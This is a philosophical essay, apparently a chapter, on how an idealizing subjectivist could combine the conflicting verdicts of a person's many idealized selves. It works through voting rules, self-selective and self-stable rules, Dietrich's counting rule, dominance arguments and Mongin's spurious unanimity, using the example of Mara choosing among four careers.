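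### Choosing a rule instead of a life

Some writers use the veil to choose decision rules rather than outcomes. People may find it easier to agree on a rule, because it applies to many future decisions and nobody knows which ones will favor her. *Veil of Ignorance Rules in Constitutional Law* (Vermeule, 2001) defines a veil rule as any rule that suppresses self-interest by making decision-makers uncertain who will gain and who will lose. Under this definition, people can still know who they are, and Rawls's version is a special case.

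James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock take this approach in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). They imagine people choosing a constitution who each want to minimize both the harm they expect from collective decisions that go against them and the time and effort they expect to spend reaching decisions. Requiring more votes reduces the harm but makes agreement harder to reach. Idealized selves have unlimited time, so only the harm matters. The reasoning then seems to support unanimity, since each self could block any decision that would harm her. But unanimity would leave Mara's activism, music and teaching unranked.

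Rae (1969), in *Decision-Rules and Individual Values in Constitutional Choice*, asks how many votes a committee should require to accept a proposal. A member loses when the committee imposes a proposal she opposes, and also when it rejects one she supports. Rae concluded that majority rule makes these losses least frequent, and Michael Taylor proved it, so the result is often called the Rae–Taylor theorem.

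Suppose, for example, that each member of a five-person committee is equally likely to vote yes or no, independently of the others. Under majority rule, a member who votes yes gets her way if at least two of the other four also vote yes, which has a probability of 11/16. By symmetry, she has the same chance if she votes no. If a proposal needs all five votes to pass, she always gets her way when she votes no, but has only a 1/16 probability of getting it when she votes yes.

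| Votes required out of 5 | Chance of getting one's way |
|---|---|
| 1 | 53% |
| 2 | 62.5% |
| 3 | 69% |
| 4 | 62.5% |
| 5 | 53% |

Rae's chooser expects to vote on many proposals and doesn't yet know which side she will be on, but idealized selves with full information already know. *Voting behind the Veil of Ignorance* (2024) models a similar difficulty with two factions that must both approve a project and gradually learn which of them it would benefit. They can approve it only while they are uncertain enough about who will win and who will lose. If Mara's selves had to agree on a rule for choosing her career, they would be too certain from the start, because the activist selves would see that plurality favours them and the musical selves would see that a runoff favours them.

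We could restore the uncertainty by having the impartial observer choose the rule. Rae's other assumptions still don't fit Mara's selves well. Their votes aren't independent, because each group votes as a bloc, and they aren't equally likely to vote yes or no on swindling. This matters less if the observer has an equal chance of being each self, because majority rule satisfies the larger side in any vote between two options. It therefore gives the observer the best chance of being satisfied, however the votes are related.

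Two other assumptions matter more. Rae considers only votes for or against a proposal, but Mara has four lives to choose from, and with three or more options, majorities can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. He also assumes that every issue matters equally to everyone, and he sets aside what he calls "positional preferences", such as when a conservative dislikes unwanted change more than unwanted stability. If Mara is already a musician, her musical selves might have a preference of this kind.

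The assumption of equal intensity fails even in a simple vote between activism and music. Music wins 60 to 40, and on the original scales the observer also prefers it, since it averages 53 and activism 48.5. But if we increase the first group's numbers by 15 per cent, activism has the higher average. An observer who maximized expected utility on those scales would then reject majority rule for this vote, even though she would still have a 60 per cent chance of being in the majority.

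## The regress of choosing a rule by a rule

Every procedure so far requires the theorist to make a choice, such as which scale to use for averaging or what happens if a negotiation fails. If she lets Mara's selves make that choice, they may disagree about it too.

Barbera and Jackson (2000), in *Choosing How to Choose*, credit Buchanan and Tullock with first raising this problem about constitutions. A constitution tells a society how to make decisions, but the society must adopt the constitution by some rule, and someone can ask how it chose that rule. Buchanan and Tullock then stepped around the question, according to Barbera and Jackson, by concentrating on unanimous consent. For Mara, we can state the problem as an argument:

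1. Mara's idealized selves disagree about which life is best for her.
2. To get a single verdict from them, a theorist needs an aggregation rule.
3. Several reasonable rules give different verdicts.
4. The theorist therefore needs a reason to use one of these rules and not another.
5. If idealizing subjectivism is true, this reason must come from what Mara or her idealized selves care about.
6. They may disagree about rules as well as lives, so the theorist needs another rule to combine their views about rules, and the problem starts again.

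The problem doesn't arise for every choice. If Mara could only be a teacher or a swindler, then plurality, the runoff and the Borda count would all select teaching, and the theorist wouldn't have to choose among the rules.

Someone who believes in objective values could reject step 5 and choose the rule that most often gives the right answer, but an idealizing subjectivist has no independent answer to test the rules against.

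### Carlsmith's three options

Carlsmith considers three ways to justify an idealization procedure: by the person's actual attitudes, by her idealized attitudes, or without appeal to her attitudes. His discussion also applies to aggregation rules, because when a theory combines the selves' verdicts, the rule is part of the procedure that determines what is good for Mara.

Carlsmith thinks full information is the best candidate for a procedure that needs no support from the person's attitudes, since someone who has it knows all the facts. But she could know them all and still not know how to settle conflicts between her values. She might try to reach *reflective equilibrium*, in which her general principles and her intuitions about cases fit together, but she would have to decide how much a principle's simplicity should count against an intuition. One suggestion is to borrow the standards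 that work in science. He asks why a preference for simplicity that helps people find the truth in physics should apply where there is no independent truth to find.

The same question arises for a voting rule that is good at finding correct answers to factual questions. The theorist could instead appeal to formal conditions like Arrow's, but she would have to decide which to give up, and this seems to require a judgment about what matters.

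Using the actual Mara's attitudes seems more in the spirit of subjectivism, but she may be as torn about procedures as she is about careers. Carlsmith imagines Bob, who would set up a different moral parliament depending on the weather, what he had for breakfast, and the order in which he had read certain books. We could ask Bob which parliament best represents his plan for working out his values, but his answer might depend on the same factors. Bob would probably agree to ignore the effect of breakfast, but the effect of the books is harder to ignore because reading is one way people are supposed to improve their values.

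Carlsmith also doubts that attitudes about procedures deserve so much power over a person's other attitudes. The woman who wants her co-worker to fail also wishes she didn't, and it isn't obvious why her desire about a desire should win. And if Mara's present views about procedures determined the right procedure, she couldn't be mistaken about which one was right. Yet people do seem to make such mistakes. If Mara favoured a procedure and then learned that it would make her give up something she cherished, she might reasonably doubt the procedure.

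The remaining option is to use whichever procedure Mara would favour if she were idealized. But to find out which one that is, the theorist must first idealize her, which already requires a procedure. A procedure could be *self-ratifying*, meaning that a person who went through it would endorse it, but Carlsmith thinks self-ratification is too easy to achieve. Someone who brainwashed him into wanting only paperclips could probably also make him regard the brainwashing as enlightenment.

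A theorist who tries to do better by adding checks may find no natural place to stop. Carlsmith imagines ten copies of himself thinking for a thousand years, with another ten spending a thousand years checking each step. He wonders why there shouldn't be a hundred copies, or a billion years, or further copies to check the checkers. A real inquiry can stop when it runs out of money or time, but these copies are hypothetical, so neither limit applies.

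### A vote on the rules

Carlsmith's point about self-ratification becomes clearer if Mara's selves vote on which of four voting rules to use. In the vote on lives, plurality selects activism, the runoff selects music, the Borda count selects teaching, and a *reverse Borda count*, in which the option with the fewest points wins, selects swindling.

Suppose also that the selves care about a rule only because of the life it leads to. The first group ranks the lives A, C, B, D, so it ranks the rules plurality, Borda, runoff, reverse Borda. If we translate the other groups' rankings the same way, the profile over rules is an exact copy of the profile over lives.

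| Rule used for both votes | Life it selects | Rule it selects |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Activism | Plurality, with 40 first choices |
| Runoff | Music | Runoff, by 60 to 40 in the second round |
| Borda count | Teaching | Borda count, with 225 points |
| Reverse Borda count | Swindling | Reverse Borda count, with 0 points |

Each of the four rules selects itself. Even the reverse Borda count does, because all 100 selves rank it last and it picks the option with the lowest score. A further vote on which rule to use for choosing the rule would have the same profile and the same four results, and so would every vote after that.

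This will happen with any *neutral* rule, meaning one that treats all the options alike, whatever their names. If the ballot contains exactly one rule for each life, replacing the lives with rules changes only the names of the options, so a neutral rule on that ballot must select itself, however bad it is.

Averaging also selects itself when used to choose a rule, because no other rule can lead to a life with a higher average as long as the scales stay the same. On Mara's original scales, averaging selects teaching, but if the first group's numbers are made five times as large, it selects activism. Someone who uses either set of scales will prefer to keep it, because switching would lead to a life with a lower average on the scales they already use.

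The random draw works differently. If the ballot contains only the draw and the Borda count, whichever self is drawn will choose the Borda count, because every self prefers teaching for certain to the draw. If plurality and the runoff are also on the ballot, the draw has a 40 per cent chance of selecting plurality, 35 per cent of selecting the runoff and 25 per cent of selecting the Borda count. On this larger ballot, the draw never selects itself, but Mara has the same odds of each life as if a randomly drawn self had chosen her life directly.

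It would be odd to count this against the draw, since the reverse Borda count passes the same test. All the selves rank the reverse Borda count last. That may be a good reason to reject it, but it has nothing to do with whether the rule endorses itself.

### Selecting itself against every rival

A stricter test might exclude more rules. Koray (2000), in *Self‐Selective Social Choice Functions Verify Arrow and Gibbard‐Satterthwaite Theorems*, calls a rule *self-selective* if it chooses itself over its rivals, and asks which rules always do so.

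Plurality fails on Mara's profile. If only plurality and the runoff are on the ballot, plurality selects the runoff, because the 60 selves who prefer music to activism also prefer the runoff. The runoff fails too, because it selects the Borda count by 65 to 35 when only those two are on the ballot. The Borda count selects itself from every ballot we can make from these four rules, but unfortunately the reverse Borda count also selects itself every time.

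At other profiles, however, the Borda count does not select itself. Suppose the second group preferred activism to teaching and so ranked the lives B, A, C, D. Activism would then win the Borda count with 215 points, against 195 for music and 190 for teaching, while the runoff would still select music. If the selves used the Borda count to choose between the two rules, the runoff would win by 60 to 40. *Self-selective social choice functions* calls such a rule inconsistent, because it "rejects itself according to its own rationale".

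Koray proved that a neutral and unanimous rule selects itself in all such cases if and only if it is a dictatorship. A rule is *unanimous* if it selects any option that every voter ranks first. The reverse Borda count is not unanimous, so the theorem does not cover it.

The proof connects the test to Arrow's theorem. Roughly, a ballot of rules can represent any subset of the lives, because each rule on it leads to one of them. Suppose a rule selects teaching when all four lives are available. To keep selecting itself when the ballot shrinks, it must still choose teaching over each remaining life. Its choice between two lives therefore can't depend on which other lives are available. Koray shows that a neutral, unanimous rule passes the test exactly when it has this independence and follows unanimous preferences, which are the conditions that lead to dictatorship in Arrow's theorem.

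A dictatorship passes the test because the dictator will always vote for the rule that gives her what she wants. But this is true of all 100 of Mara's selves, so a dictatorship by an activist self selects itself, and so does one by a musical self. Even if the theorist were willing to accept a dictator, she couldn't use the test to decide which self to appoint.

The theorem covers rules that use only rankings, so it doesn't apply to averaging. An averaging rule with fixed scales is always among its own top choices, and it needn't give any self special power. No rule that uses only rankings and treats the selves alike can pass the test, so the test is too strict for rules of that kind. It is too lenient for rules that use utilities, because every choice of scales passes.

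The test may be too demanding. Mara needs a rule for her own selves, and it seems unfair to reject the Borda count because it would lose to the runoff if those selves had different preferences. *Self-selective social choice functions* considers a society whose constitution excludes inefficient rules before the comparison begins. This makes the test easier to pass, since each rule has fewer rivals. Excluding inefficient rules seems sensible, but someone has to justify the constitution, and the test can't do that because it applies only after the constitution is in place.

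### Rules that nobody can vote out

Barbera and Jackson require less than Koray does. They give the existing rule an advantage and ask only whether the voters, using that rule, would replace it with another.

In their model, a committee votes on proposed changes, and a rule sets how many votes a change needs to pass. A rule that requires *s* votes is *self-stable* if there is no other rule that at least *s* voters prefer to it. The voters compare rules before they know which changes they will support, but each knows how likely she is to support a change.

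They illustrate instability with a case from California. School bond measures there needed two thirds of the vote, but a simple majority could change that requirement. In 2000, 53.4 per cent of voters supported Proposition 39, which lowered the threshold to 55 per cent.

If all the voters are equally likely to support change and their number is odd, majority rule is the only self-stable rule. This is true even if each voter has only a 1 per cent chance of supporting change. Suppose three of five voters turn out to want change. Each voter knows in advance that she is more likely to be among the three than among the two, so she wants the three to win.

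Voters who differ in how likely they are to support change may have no self-stable rule. In one example, three voters each have a 1/2 chance of supporting change, a fourth has a 3/8 chance and a fifth has a 3/16 chance. The first three prefer a rule that requires two votes for change, the fourth prefers three and the fifth prefers four. If the rule requires two votes, the fourth and fifth voters can raise the requirement to three. If it requires three, the first three can lower it to two. If it requires four, everyone but the fifth voter will vote to lower it to three. All five would abandon a rule that required one vote or five.

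Barbera and Jackson show that a society can always avoid this by having a separate rule for amendments. In every society they consider, a constitution that uses majority rule for ordinary decisions and requires unanimity to change that rule is self-stable, because any proposed change would make at least one voter worse off. An opponent of majority rule lacks the votes to change it, but that gives her no reason to accept it.

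A further difficulty is that Mara's selves already know which lives they prefer. Barbera and Jackson argue that voting on rules makes no difference once voters know this. Suppose Mara is an activist, and 60 of her 100 selves want her to switch to music. If a switch needs 55 votes, it passes. The other 40 selves would like to raise the requirement, but they don't have the 55 votes needed to change it. If a switch needs 70 votes, it fails, and the 60 selves who would like to lower the requirement don't have the 70 votes to do so. Both rules are therefore self-stable, although they lead to different lives for Mara.

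### Counting procedures without choosing one

In *How to reach legitimate decisions when the procedure is controversial*, Dietrich develops the idea that a group might manage without agreeing on a procedure if its members' different procedures often lead to the same decision. He doubts that a group that can't agree on a procedure will find it easier to agree on a procedure for choosing procedures. The higher level may have more options, and more complicated ones, and the group could keep moving up levels without ever agreeing.

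Dietrich proposes that each person name the procedure she judges to be right, even if another would get her what she wants. Someone could think the Borda count is right while knowing that plurality would elect her favourite candidate. The group then applies all the named procedures to its actual profile and chooses the option that the most people's procedures select. He calls this the *counting rule*.

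Suppose 45 of Mara's selves think plurality is the right procedure, 30 favour the Borda count, and 25 favour always choosing a Condorcet winner. If they chose a procedure by plurality, plurality would win and select activism. The counting rule selects teaching instead, because the other 55 selves favour procedures that select it. Those 55 don't have to settle whether the Borda count is better than choosing a Condorcet winner.

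Dietrich derives the counting rule from conditions that require it to treat everyone's chosen procedure equally, respond to additional support, and favour no procedure or option over another. He also assumes that everyone judges exactly one procedure to be right and reports it honestly, and that the group may not use information about which options are close to each other. This last assumption seems wrong in an example he gives, where three people's procedures recommend building two houses, one house and no house. The counting rule declares a tie, but one house is the natural compromise. The assumption may also be wrong for Mara, since her selves' rankings place teaching between activism and music.

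The proposal works best if the selves have views about procedures independent of their views about careers. Such views could come from the actual Mara, who might think fairness requires counting everyone's second choices. But if each self judges a procedure only by its result, she will name one that leads to her favourite life. The counting rule then selects activism, as plurality does, by 40 votes to 35 for music and 25 for teaching.

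A self might also reject the counting rule itself. Dietrich supports the rule by assuming that a group's own judgments about procedures should determine how it decides. A self who thinks the Borda count is right could deny this and say that other selves' mistakes about procedures shouldn't count. Even selves who accept the assumption may disagree about how to apply it. Dietrich admits that if we also knew which procedures people judged worst, we could use this information in several plausible ways and would face the same kind of dilemma again.

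### When the levels agree

The regress might end by itself if all the rules at some level led to the same life. As shown earlier, this never happens when plurality, the runoff, the Borda count and the reverse Borda count are all on the ballot. It does happen on some smaller ballots, with the selves again ranking the rules by their results.

| Rules on the ballot | What each rule selects | Resulting life |
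|---|---|---|
| Plurality and runoff | Both select the runoff, 60 to 40 | Music |
| Plurality and Borda count | Both select the Borda count, 60 to 40 | Teaching |
| Runoff and Borda count | Both select the Borda count, 65 to 35 | Teaching |
| All three | Each selects itself | No agreement |

When only two rules are on the ballot, both amount to a majority vote, so they must pick the same winner. The regress then ends after one step, but the result depends on which two rules the theorist starts with. Mara becomes a musician if they are plurality and the runoff, and a teacher if they are plurality and the Borda count. The theorist would have to justify the ballot before relying on the result, and the selves will disagree about the ballot for the same reasons that they disagree about the rules.

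The philosophers Andrew Sepielli and Christian Tarsney have both written about a similar regress in moral uncertainty. Someone who doesn't know which moral theory is true may also not know which rule to follow when she is uncertain, or how to choose between such rules. Tarsney's solution is that at least one principle of rationality applies to people whether or not they accept it. This resembles Carlsmith's option of a procedure that doesn't depend on the person's attitudes, so an idealizing subjectivist would have to explain where the principle gets its authority.

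Philip Trammell proposed a different solution in 2021, in which the values at successive levels approach a *fixed point*, a value that stays the same at the next level up. His solution requires a cardinal measure of how strong the case for each option is, and some conditions on how each level responds to the one below.

An example shows how values could converge in this way. Suppose two methods of valuing music for Mara give it 40 and 80 on an agreed scale, and two people propose compromises. The cautious one gives three quarters of the weight to the lower number and gets 50, while the bold one gives three quarters to the higher number and gets 70. If they apply the same weights to these results, they get 55 and 65, and then 57.5 and 62.5. The gap halves each time and both sequences approach 60, so they never have to decide whether caution or boldness is right.

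The example depends on both people being willing to compromise. If the cautious person always took the lower number and the bold person always took the higher one, they would get 40 and 80 at every level. The limit also depends on which compromises are allowed. If the cautious person gave 90 per cent of the weight to the lower number and the bold person took the midpoint, the values would approach about 46.7 instead of 60.

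This works like the repeated averaging that Lehrer and Wagner proposed for judges who disagree, so it too would need a common scale. Mara's selves don't have one, and they could also disagree about which scale to use. Voting rules don't need a scale, but they can't converge gradually, because there is no midpoint between selecting music and selecting teaching.

Someone unsure about morality may think there is a correct answer at every level, even if she never finds it. Her regress could leave her without guidance, but it doesn't threaten the truth of any moral theory. But for an idealizing subjectivist, if the levels never settle on a verdict, it may be neither true nor false that teaching is better for Mara than music.

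### Circles, endless series and arbitrary stops

A theorist who defends the Borda count because it wins a Borda count among rules is reasoning in a circle. She gets a definite answer, but someone who prefers plurality can defend plurality the same way and get activism. If she tries to escape by justifying each vote with a vote at a higher level, she starts an infinite series. Some infinite series approach a definite result, as the compromises about music approach 60. Mara's votes on the four rules don't, because every level gives the same four answers.

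The theorist could also stop at some level simply because she has to stop somewhere. That would be arbitrary, which is a problem when stopping elsewhere would give a different answer. Nobody can say exactly how many years of reflection are enough for an idealized self, but the exact number doesn't matter if a thousand years and a billion years would lead Mara to the same life. Carlsmith makes a similar point about vague concepts, noting that there are bald people even though nobody can say exactly where baldness begins. In Mara's case, the levels are all alike, so it doesn't matter where the theorist stops, but it matters a great deal which rule she is using when she does. Whether Mara herself could end the series by making a decision is a separate question, since a decision might have an authority that her existing attitudes lack.

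If the levels did converge, the result would be stable: going up another level wouldn't change it. Stability alone doesn't give the result authority over Mara. Barbera and Jackson say they aim to explain which constitutions can survive, not to show that these are better than others. A bad rule can survive because its opponents never have enough votes to remove it, just as successful brainwashing can survive because its victim doesn't want to reverse it.

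Convergence can still help Mara if it happens across a wide range of rules. Suppose she is confident that at least one rule on a ballot is acceptable, but doesn't know which. If every rule on the ballot led to teaching, she could accept teaching because an acceptable rule selects it. The other rules' agreement would only mean that she didn't have to identify the acceptable one. The more rules the ballot contains, the more confident she can be that one of them is acceptable. But a ballot containing every rule would include the reverse Borda count, which selects swindling whatever the other rules select.

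## Rules that can be rejected without knowing the best one

Agreement among all possible rules is too much to hope for, because some rules are as bad as the reverse Borda count. A theorist might try to remove the bad rules first. Carlsmith's remark about the voting procedure under which everyone loses horribly suggests that she can do this before she knows which rule is best. He gives the idea only half a sentence, but we can reconstruct it as an argument:

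1. Mara's selves disagree about which rule to use, and nobody has shown that any rule is best.
2. Under some rule R, every self does badly by its own standards, and there is an available rule S under which every self does better.
3. If every self prefers S to R, then S is a better rule for Mara to use than R.
4. Mara should therefore not use R while S is available, even if S isn't the best rule.
5. So the rules are not all on an equal footing.

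The argument works because we can compare two rules without knowing which rule is best. The economist Amartya Sen makes a similar point about justice in *The Idea of Justice* (2009). He thinks we can judge one society more just than another without first describing a perfectly just one, in the same way that we can compare the heights of two mountains without knowing that Everest is the highest in the world.

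A rule R can be rejected if some other rule S *dominates* it, meaning that every self prefers S to R. Whether the selves do horribly under R matters less. If every available rule led to a life that all the selves hated, Mara would still have reason to use the least bad one, and a rule under which everyone does fairly well is still worth rejecting if everyone would do better under another. Unanimous preferences can't form a circle when each self's own preferences are consistent, so if there are finitely many rules, at least one is always undominated.

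### The two rules Mara can discard

Suppose again that the selves value a rule only for its result. The table shows what each of five rules is worth to each group.

| Rule | Result | First group | Second group | Third group | Dominated by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Activism | 100 | 10 | 20 | None |
| Runoff | Music | 20 | 100 | 40 | None |
| Borda count | Teaching | 70 | 60 | 100 | None |
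| Random draw | One of the three | 64.5 | 54 | 47 | Borda count |
| Reverse Borda count | Swindling | 0 | 0 | 0 | All the others |

Mara can reject the random draw and the reverse Borda count, even though the reverse Borda count selects itself when used to choose among the rules. The other three rules remain because each gives some group of her idealized selves its favourite life. Rejecting two rules therefore doesn't settle whether Mara should be an activist, a musician or a teacher.

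The draw is discarded because the Borda count dominates it, but it isn't worse than every rule that survives. Sixty selves prefer it to plurality, and sixty-five prefer it to the runoff. No other rule dominates it, so if Mara couldn't use the Borda count or any other rule that selects teaching, she would have to consider the draw again.

A rule can't be dominated if it is certain to give some self its favourite life. Some very strange rules therefore survive, including "do whatever the seventeenth self wants" and "choose the life whose name comes first in the alphabet", which happens to select activism. We could exclude the alphabetical rule by considering other profiles, because it would select activism even if every self ranked activism last. But the seventeenth self's dictatorship passes this stricter test too, because she would never choose a life when she and all the others preferred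 another.

The stricter test excludes at least one respectable procedure. Suppose Mara holds a series of two-way majority votes and keeps the winner each time, and that she has three selves with these rankings:

| Self | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self 1 | Activism | Jazz | Bach | Teaching |
| Self 2 | Jazz | Bach | Teaching | Activism |
| Self 3 | Teaching | Activism | Jazz | Bach |

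Mara starts with a vote between jazz and activism, and activism wins. Activism then loses to teaching, and teaching loses to Bach. Mara would spend her life playing Bach, although all three selves would rather she played jazz. Each vote looks fair, so someone could easily recommend the procedure without noticing the problem.

### A vote among voting specialists

*And the loser is... Plurality Voting* (Laslier, 2011) describes real experts trying something similar at a workshop on voting procedures in Normandy from 30 July to 2 August 2010. The participants couldn't agree on the best voting rule, so they voted on which one their town should use to elect its mayor. They nominated 18 rules and used *approval voting*, in which each voter approves as many options as she likes and the option with the most approvals wins. Twenty-two people voted, one abstained, and the average ballot approved 3.55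 rules. The table gives the results for eight of the rules.

| Rule | How it chooses a winner | Approvals out of 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Approval voting | Most approvals | 15 |
| Alternative vote | Repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first choices and transfers the votes | 10 |
| Copeland | Most rivals beaten head-to-head | 9 |
| Kemeny | Top of the ranking that best fits the voters' pairwise preferences | 8 |
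| Two-round majority | Runoff between the top two, unless someone has a majority | 6 |
| Borda count | Most points for positions in the rankings | 4 |
| Range voting | Highest average grade | 2 |
| Plurality | Most first choices | 0 |

Seven of the 22 voters didn't approve the winning rule, but nobody approved plurality. Zwicker, who had suggested the vote, had never expected the group to agree on a single best rule, but he came to hope it might agree that plurality was terrible. This kind of agreement is close to what Carlsmith has in mind.

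The vote still falls short of unanimous rejection in the sense the argument needs. Felsenthal, one of the voters, later ranked all 18 rules and put plurality fourteenth and approval voting sixteenth, so approval voting did not dominate plurality. Perhaps another rule did, but these ballots don't show this, because a voter who approves neither of two rules may prefer either one. They would have shown it only if all 22 voters had approved the same rule. Two obscure rules also received no approvals, and Felsenthal ranked them fifth and sixth.

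The vote also used approval voting, the rule that won. Another participant, Gehrlein, remarked that approval voting was the clear winner "when voting is done by Approval Voting". Tideman thought approval voting was a reasonable way to measure support for the rules, but he would have wanted rankings and direct comparisons before the group collectively judged which was best. Laslier counted the ballots in several other ways and got similar results, but all of these counts used the same approvals.

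Tideman also complained that approval voting leaves each voter to decide how good an option must be to approve it. For Mara's selves, this decision can change the winner. If each approves every life it gives at least 60 points, teaching wins with 100 approvals, but if each approves only its favourite, activism wins with 40.

The specialists' interests also differed from those of Mara's selves. They were choosing a rule for an imaginary election, so none of them had a favourite candidate to protect. Merlin, for instance, called plurality the worst rule on the list because it can elect a candidate who would lose to every other candidate head-to-head. If we leave out swindling, plurality does this in Mara's case by choosing activism, which loses by 60 to 40 to both music and teaching. But the 40 activist selves, who judge rules by their results, would have no reason to mind. The theorist could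 use Merlin's criterion to reject plurality only if she could justify the criterion to those selves, or justify overruling them.

### Comparing lives without an exact scale

Unanimity leaves so many rules standing partly because it ignores how strong the selves' preferences are. Sen (1970), in *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability*, observed that earlier writers had concentrated on the extremes where people's welfare is either fully comparable or not comparable at all, and he was interested in the cases in between. When Nero burned Rome, for example, we can't say exactly how his pleasure compares with the other Romans' losses, but it would be strange to conclude that we have no idea whether total welfare went up or down.

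Sen calculates the total with many sets of weights. One option is better than another if it has the higher total on every set we consider reasonable. If reasonable sets give different rankings, the two options are unranked.

To apply this to Mara, we can multiply the three groups' utilities by positive numbers *a*, *b* and *c*. Teaching's lead over swindling in the average is then

0.40 × 70*a* + 0.35 × 60*b* + 0.25 × 100*c* = 28*a* + 21*b* + 25*c*.

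This is always positive, so swindling loses to teaching on every scaling. Teaching's lead over the other two lives depends on the numbers:

- over activism: −12*a* + 17.5*b* + 20*c*
- over music: 20*a* − 14*b* + 15*c*

If *a*, *b* and *c* can be any positive numbers, each of these leads can be negative, and Mara's three lives are unranked, just as they are under Adler's Unanimity Rule. But both leads are positive whenever each of the three numbers is less than 2.5 times each of the others. If the theorist is confident that the original scales aren't wrong by more than that, she can conclude that teaching is best and also reject plurality and the runoff, without finding the correct scale. Activism and music remain unranked, because a 15 per cent increase in *a* is enough to reverse their order.

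A rough limit is the most promising way to extend the rejection argument, because it should be easier to defend than an exact scale. Pettigrew's comparisons might provide one, since two selves with different memories of the actual Mara could still agree roughly about how much she liked chocolate. But the limit would have to allow for disputes about counting, since splitting each of the second group's paths in two has the same effect on the comparison as doubling *b*. And an activist self who thinks her own group's gains matter five times as much as the others' would reject the limit, so the theorist couldn't claim unanimous support for it.

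In *Hard Choices* (1986), Levi denies that a person whose own values conflict must always have a single ranking that resolves the conflict. She may have to choose before she has balanced her values, and her choice can be rational if it is *admissible*, even if it isn't optimal. Under his basic test, given in *Conditional Choice with a Vacuous Second Tier*, an option is admissible if it maximizes expected utility on at least one permissible pair of probabilities and utilities. If every positive scaling is permissible, activism, music and teaching all pass. Swindling and the random draw fail, because teaching beats them on every scaling.

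Levi's test can reject options that dominance doesn't. In the first two groups' choice between activism, music and a part-time life, neither activism nor music dominates the part-time life. Levi's test still rejects the part-time life, because it doesn't have the highest average on any scaling.

This may not be enough to reject the part-time life. Mara knows that, on any scaling, some other option beats it, but she doesn't know which option to choose instead, and a self who fears activism might prefer the compromise. This doubt arises only if she can't toss a coin between activism and music, because the toss dominates the part-time life.

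Partial rankings need more care if the selves themselves leave some lives unranked. To avoid circular rankings, the theorist must count one life as better than another only if some self prefers it and all the others rank it at least as high. It isn't enough that no self thinks it worse, since a self may have no opinion. Hedden argues in *Parity and Pareto* that principles with this weaker requirement lead to circles. Suppose one self prefers activism to music, another music to teaching, and a third teaching to activism, and none has any other preferences among these lives. The weaker requirement would then make activism better than music, music better than teaching, and teaching better than activism.

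### Whether unanimity is just another rule

The third step of the argument itself seems to use a rule, that Mara should reject anything if every self prefers the same alternative to it. If the selves need a rule to choose between rules, starting with this one might seem arbitrary. Adler's result may make the objection look stronger, because he needs several axioms to derive his Unanimity Rule, and a theorist could deny some of them.

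The rejection argument uses only part of Adler's rule. Adler holds that one option is at least as good as another if, and only if, every advisor ranks it at least as high. The "only if" makes two lives incomparable when advisors disagree about which is better, and it is the part that depends on controversial axioms such as Independence. The rejection argument relies only on the claim that unanimous preference is enough to make one option better than another. It leaves open whether an option can be better without unanimity, so a theorist can accept it and still use the Borda count or averaging to choose among the options that remain.

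An idealizing subjectivist also has a special reason to accept this weaker claim. If Mara had only one idealized self, that self's preference for teaching over swindling would settle the matter. She has 100, and the theorist doesn't know which of them, if any, has more authority than the rest. That doesn't affect this comparison, because all 100 prefer teaching. The theorist therefore doesn't need to justify overruling any of them, as she would with a rule whose result some selves reject.

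A defender of the reverse Borda count can still reply that his rule selects both swindling and itself. We can't refute him by his own rule, but none of Mara's selves will support him. If a reason to use one rule over another must come from what Mara or her selves care about, he has no reason to use his. Asking how to choose between the two Borda counts doesn't help him either, because the selves will all prefer any method that leads to the ordinary one.

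This defence depends on the selves caring only about results. Suppose one musical self thinks a lottery is the only respectful way to settle a disagreement between equals. She might prefer the draw to the Borda count even though, on results alone, she would rather Mara taught than faced the draw's odds. The selves would then no longer agree to reject the draw.

### Agreement for opposite reasons

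Even a unanimous preference may count for little if people hold it for opposite reasons. Mongin (2016), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, imagines a poor, traditional country that could build a bridge to a richer, rapidly modernizing neighbour. Some of its people want the bridge because they expect it to end their traditional way of life. The others want to keep that way of life, and they want the bridge because they expect it to bring only a little extra convenience. Mongin calls this agreement *spurious unanimity* and thinks it gives an outside observer no reason to favour building the bridge.

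People can reach spurious agreement about voting rules too. *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025) gives an example in which some voters want to pass an amendment, others want to block it, and each side believes that more than two thirds of the electorate is on its side. Both sides support a rule that requires a two-thirds majority, because both expect to win. Selves could also spuriously agree to reject a rule, if the activist selves expect it to select music and the musical selves expect it to select activism.

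Fully informed selves wouldn't make these mistakes, since they know what each rule selects. But Mongin argues that unanimity can be spurious even when everyone knows all the consequences. In a second version of his example, everyone knows that the bridge will end the traditional way of life and make life more convenient for the poor. The "cynics" want the traditional way of life to end but don't want life to become more convenient for the poor, because they think the poor will demand more political influence once they are better off. The "sentimentalists" have the opposite preferences. Each group thinks the effect it likes outweighs the other, so both support the bridge.

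We can add some numbers to see what might go wrong:

| | End of traditional life | Convenience for the poor | Bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cynics | +3 | −1 | +2 |
| Sentimentalists | −1 | +3 | +2 |
| Observer who shares both dislikes | −1 | −1 | −2 |

Someone who agreed with each group only about what it dislikes would oppose the bridge. Mongin concludes that the observer must decide for herself whether the effects are good or bad, and that she can't infer this from the groups' agreement.

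Mara's selves reject the draw for opposite reasons of this sort, since the first group mainly fears music and the second mainly fears activism. Suppose a self shared the first group's enthusiasm for activism and the second group's for music, giving each 100, and gave teaching 60. The draw would be worth 90 to her, so she would prefer it to teaching.

Swindling is different because all the selves give it 0 and give every other life more. It therefore comes last however we combine their attitudes to the individual lives. The selves may dislike it for different reasons, such as that it hurts people or that it would leave Mara no time for music, but these reasons all count against it. Mongin's definition of spurious unanimity covers any difference in reasons, though his argument that the observer would have to arbitrate between the reasons seems to work only when they conflict.

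An idealizing subjectivist can also answer him about the draw. If the imagined self who loves both activism and music is one of Mara's idealized selves, then those selves don't unanimously reject the draw. If she isn't, it is unclear why her opinion should matter, because the theory gives authority only to Mara's idealized selves. Mongin's observer differs because she has to judge for herself what is good for the country.

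This reply seems correct, but it requires the theorist to be very sure that no such self exists. One way of idealizing Mara could easily produce someone who loved both activism and music, so the case against the draw looks much weaker than the case against swindling.

*Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) proposes respecting unanimous preferences only when people have the same tastes, because two politicians with opposed ideologies can reach a spurious agreement even if they consider the same range of probabilities reasonable. A similar restriction would probably let Mara reject swindling but not the draw.

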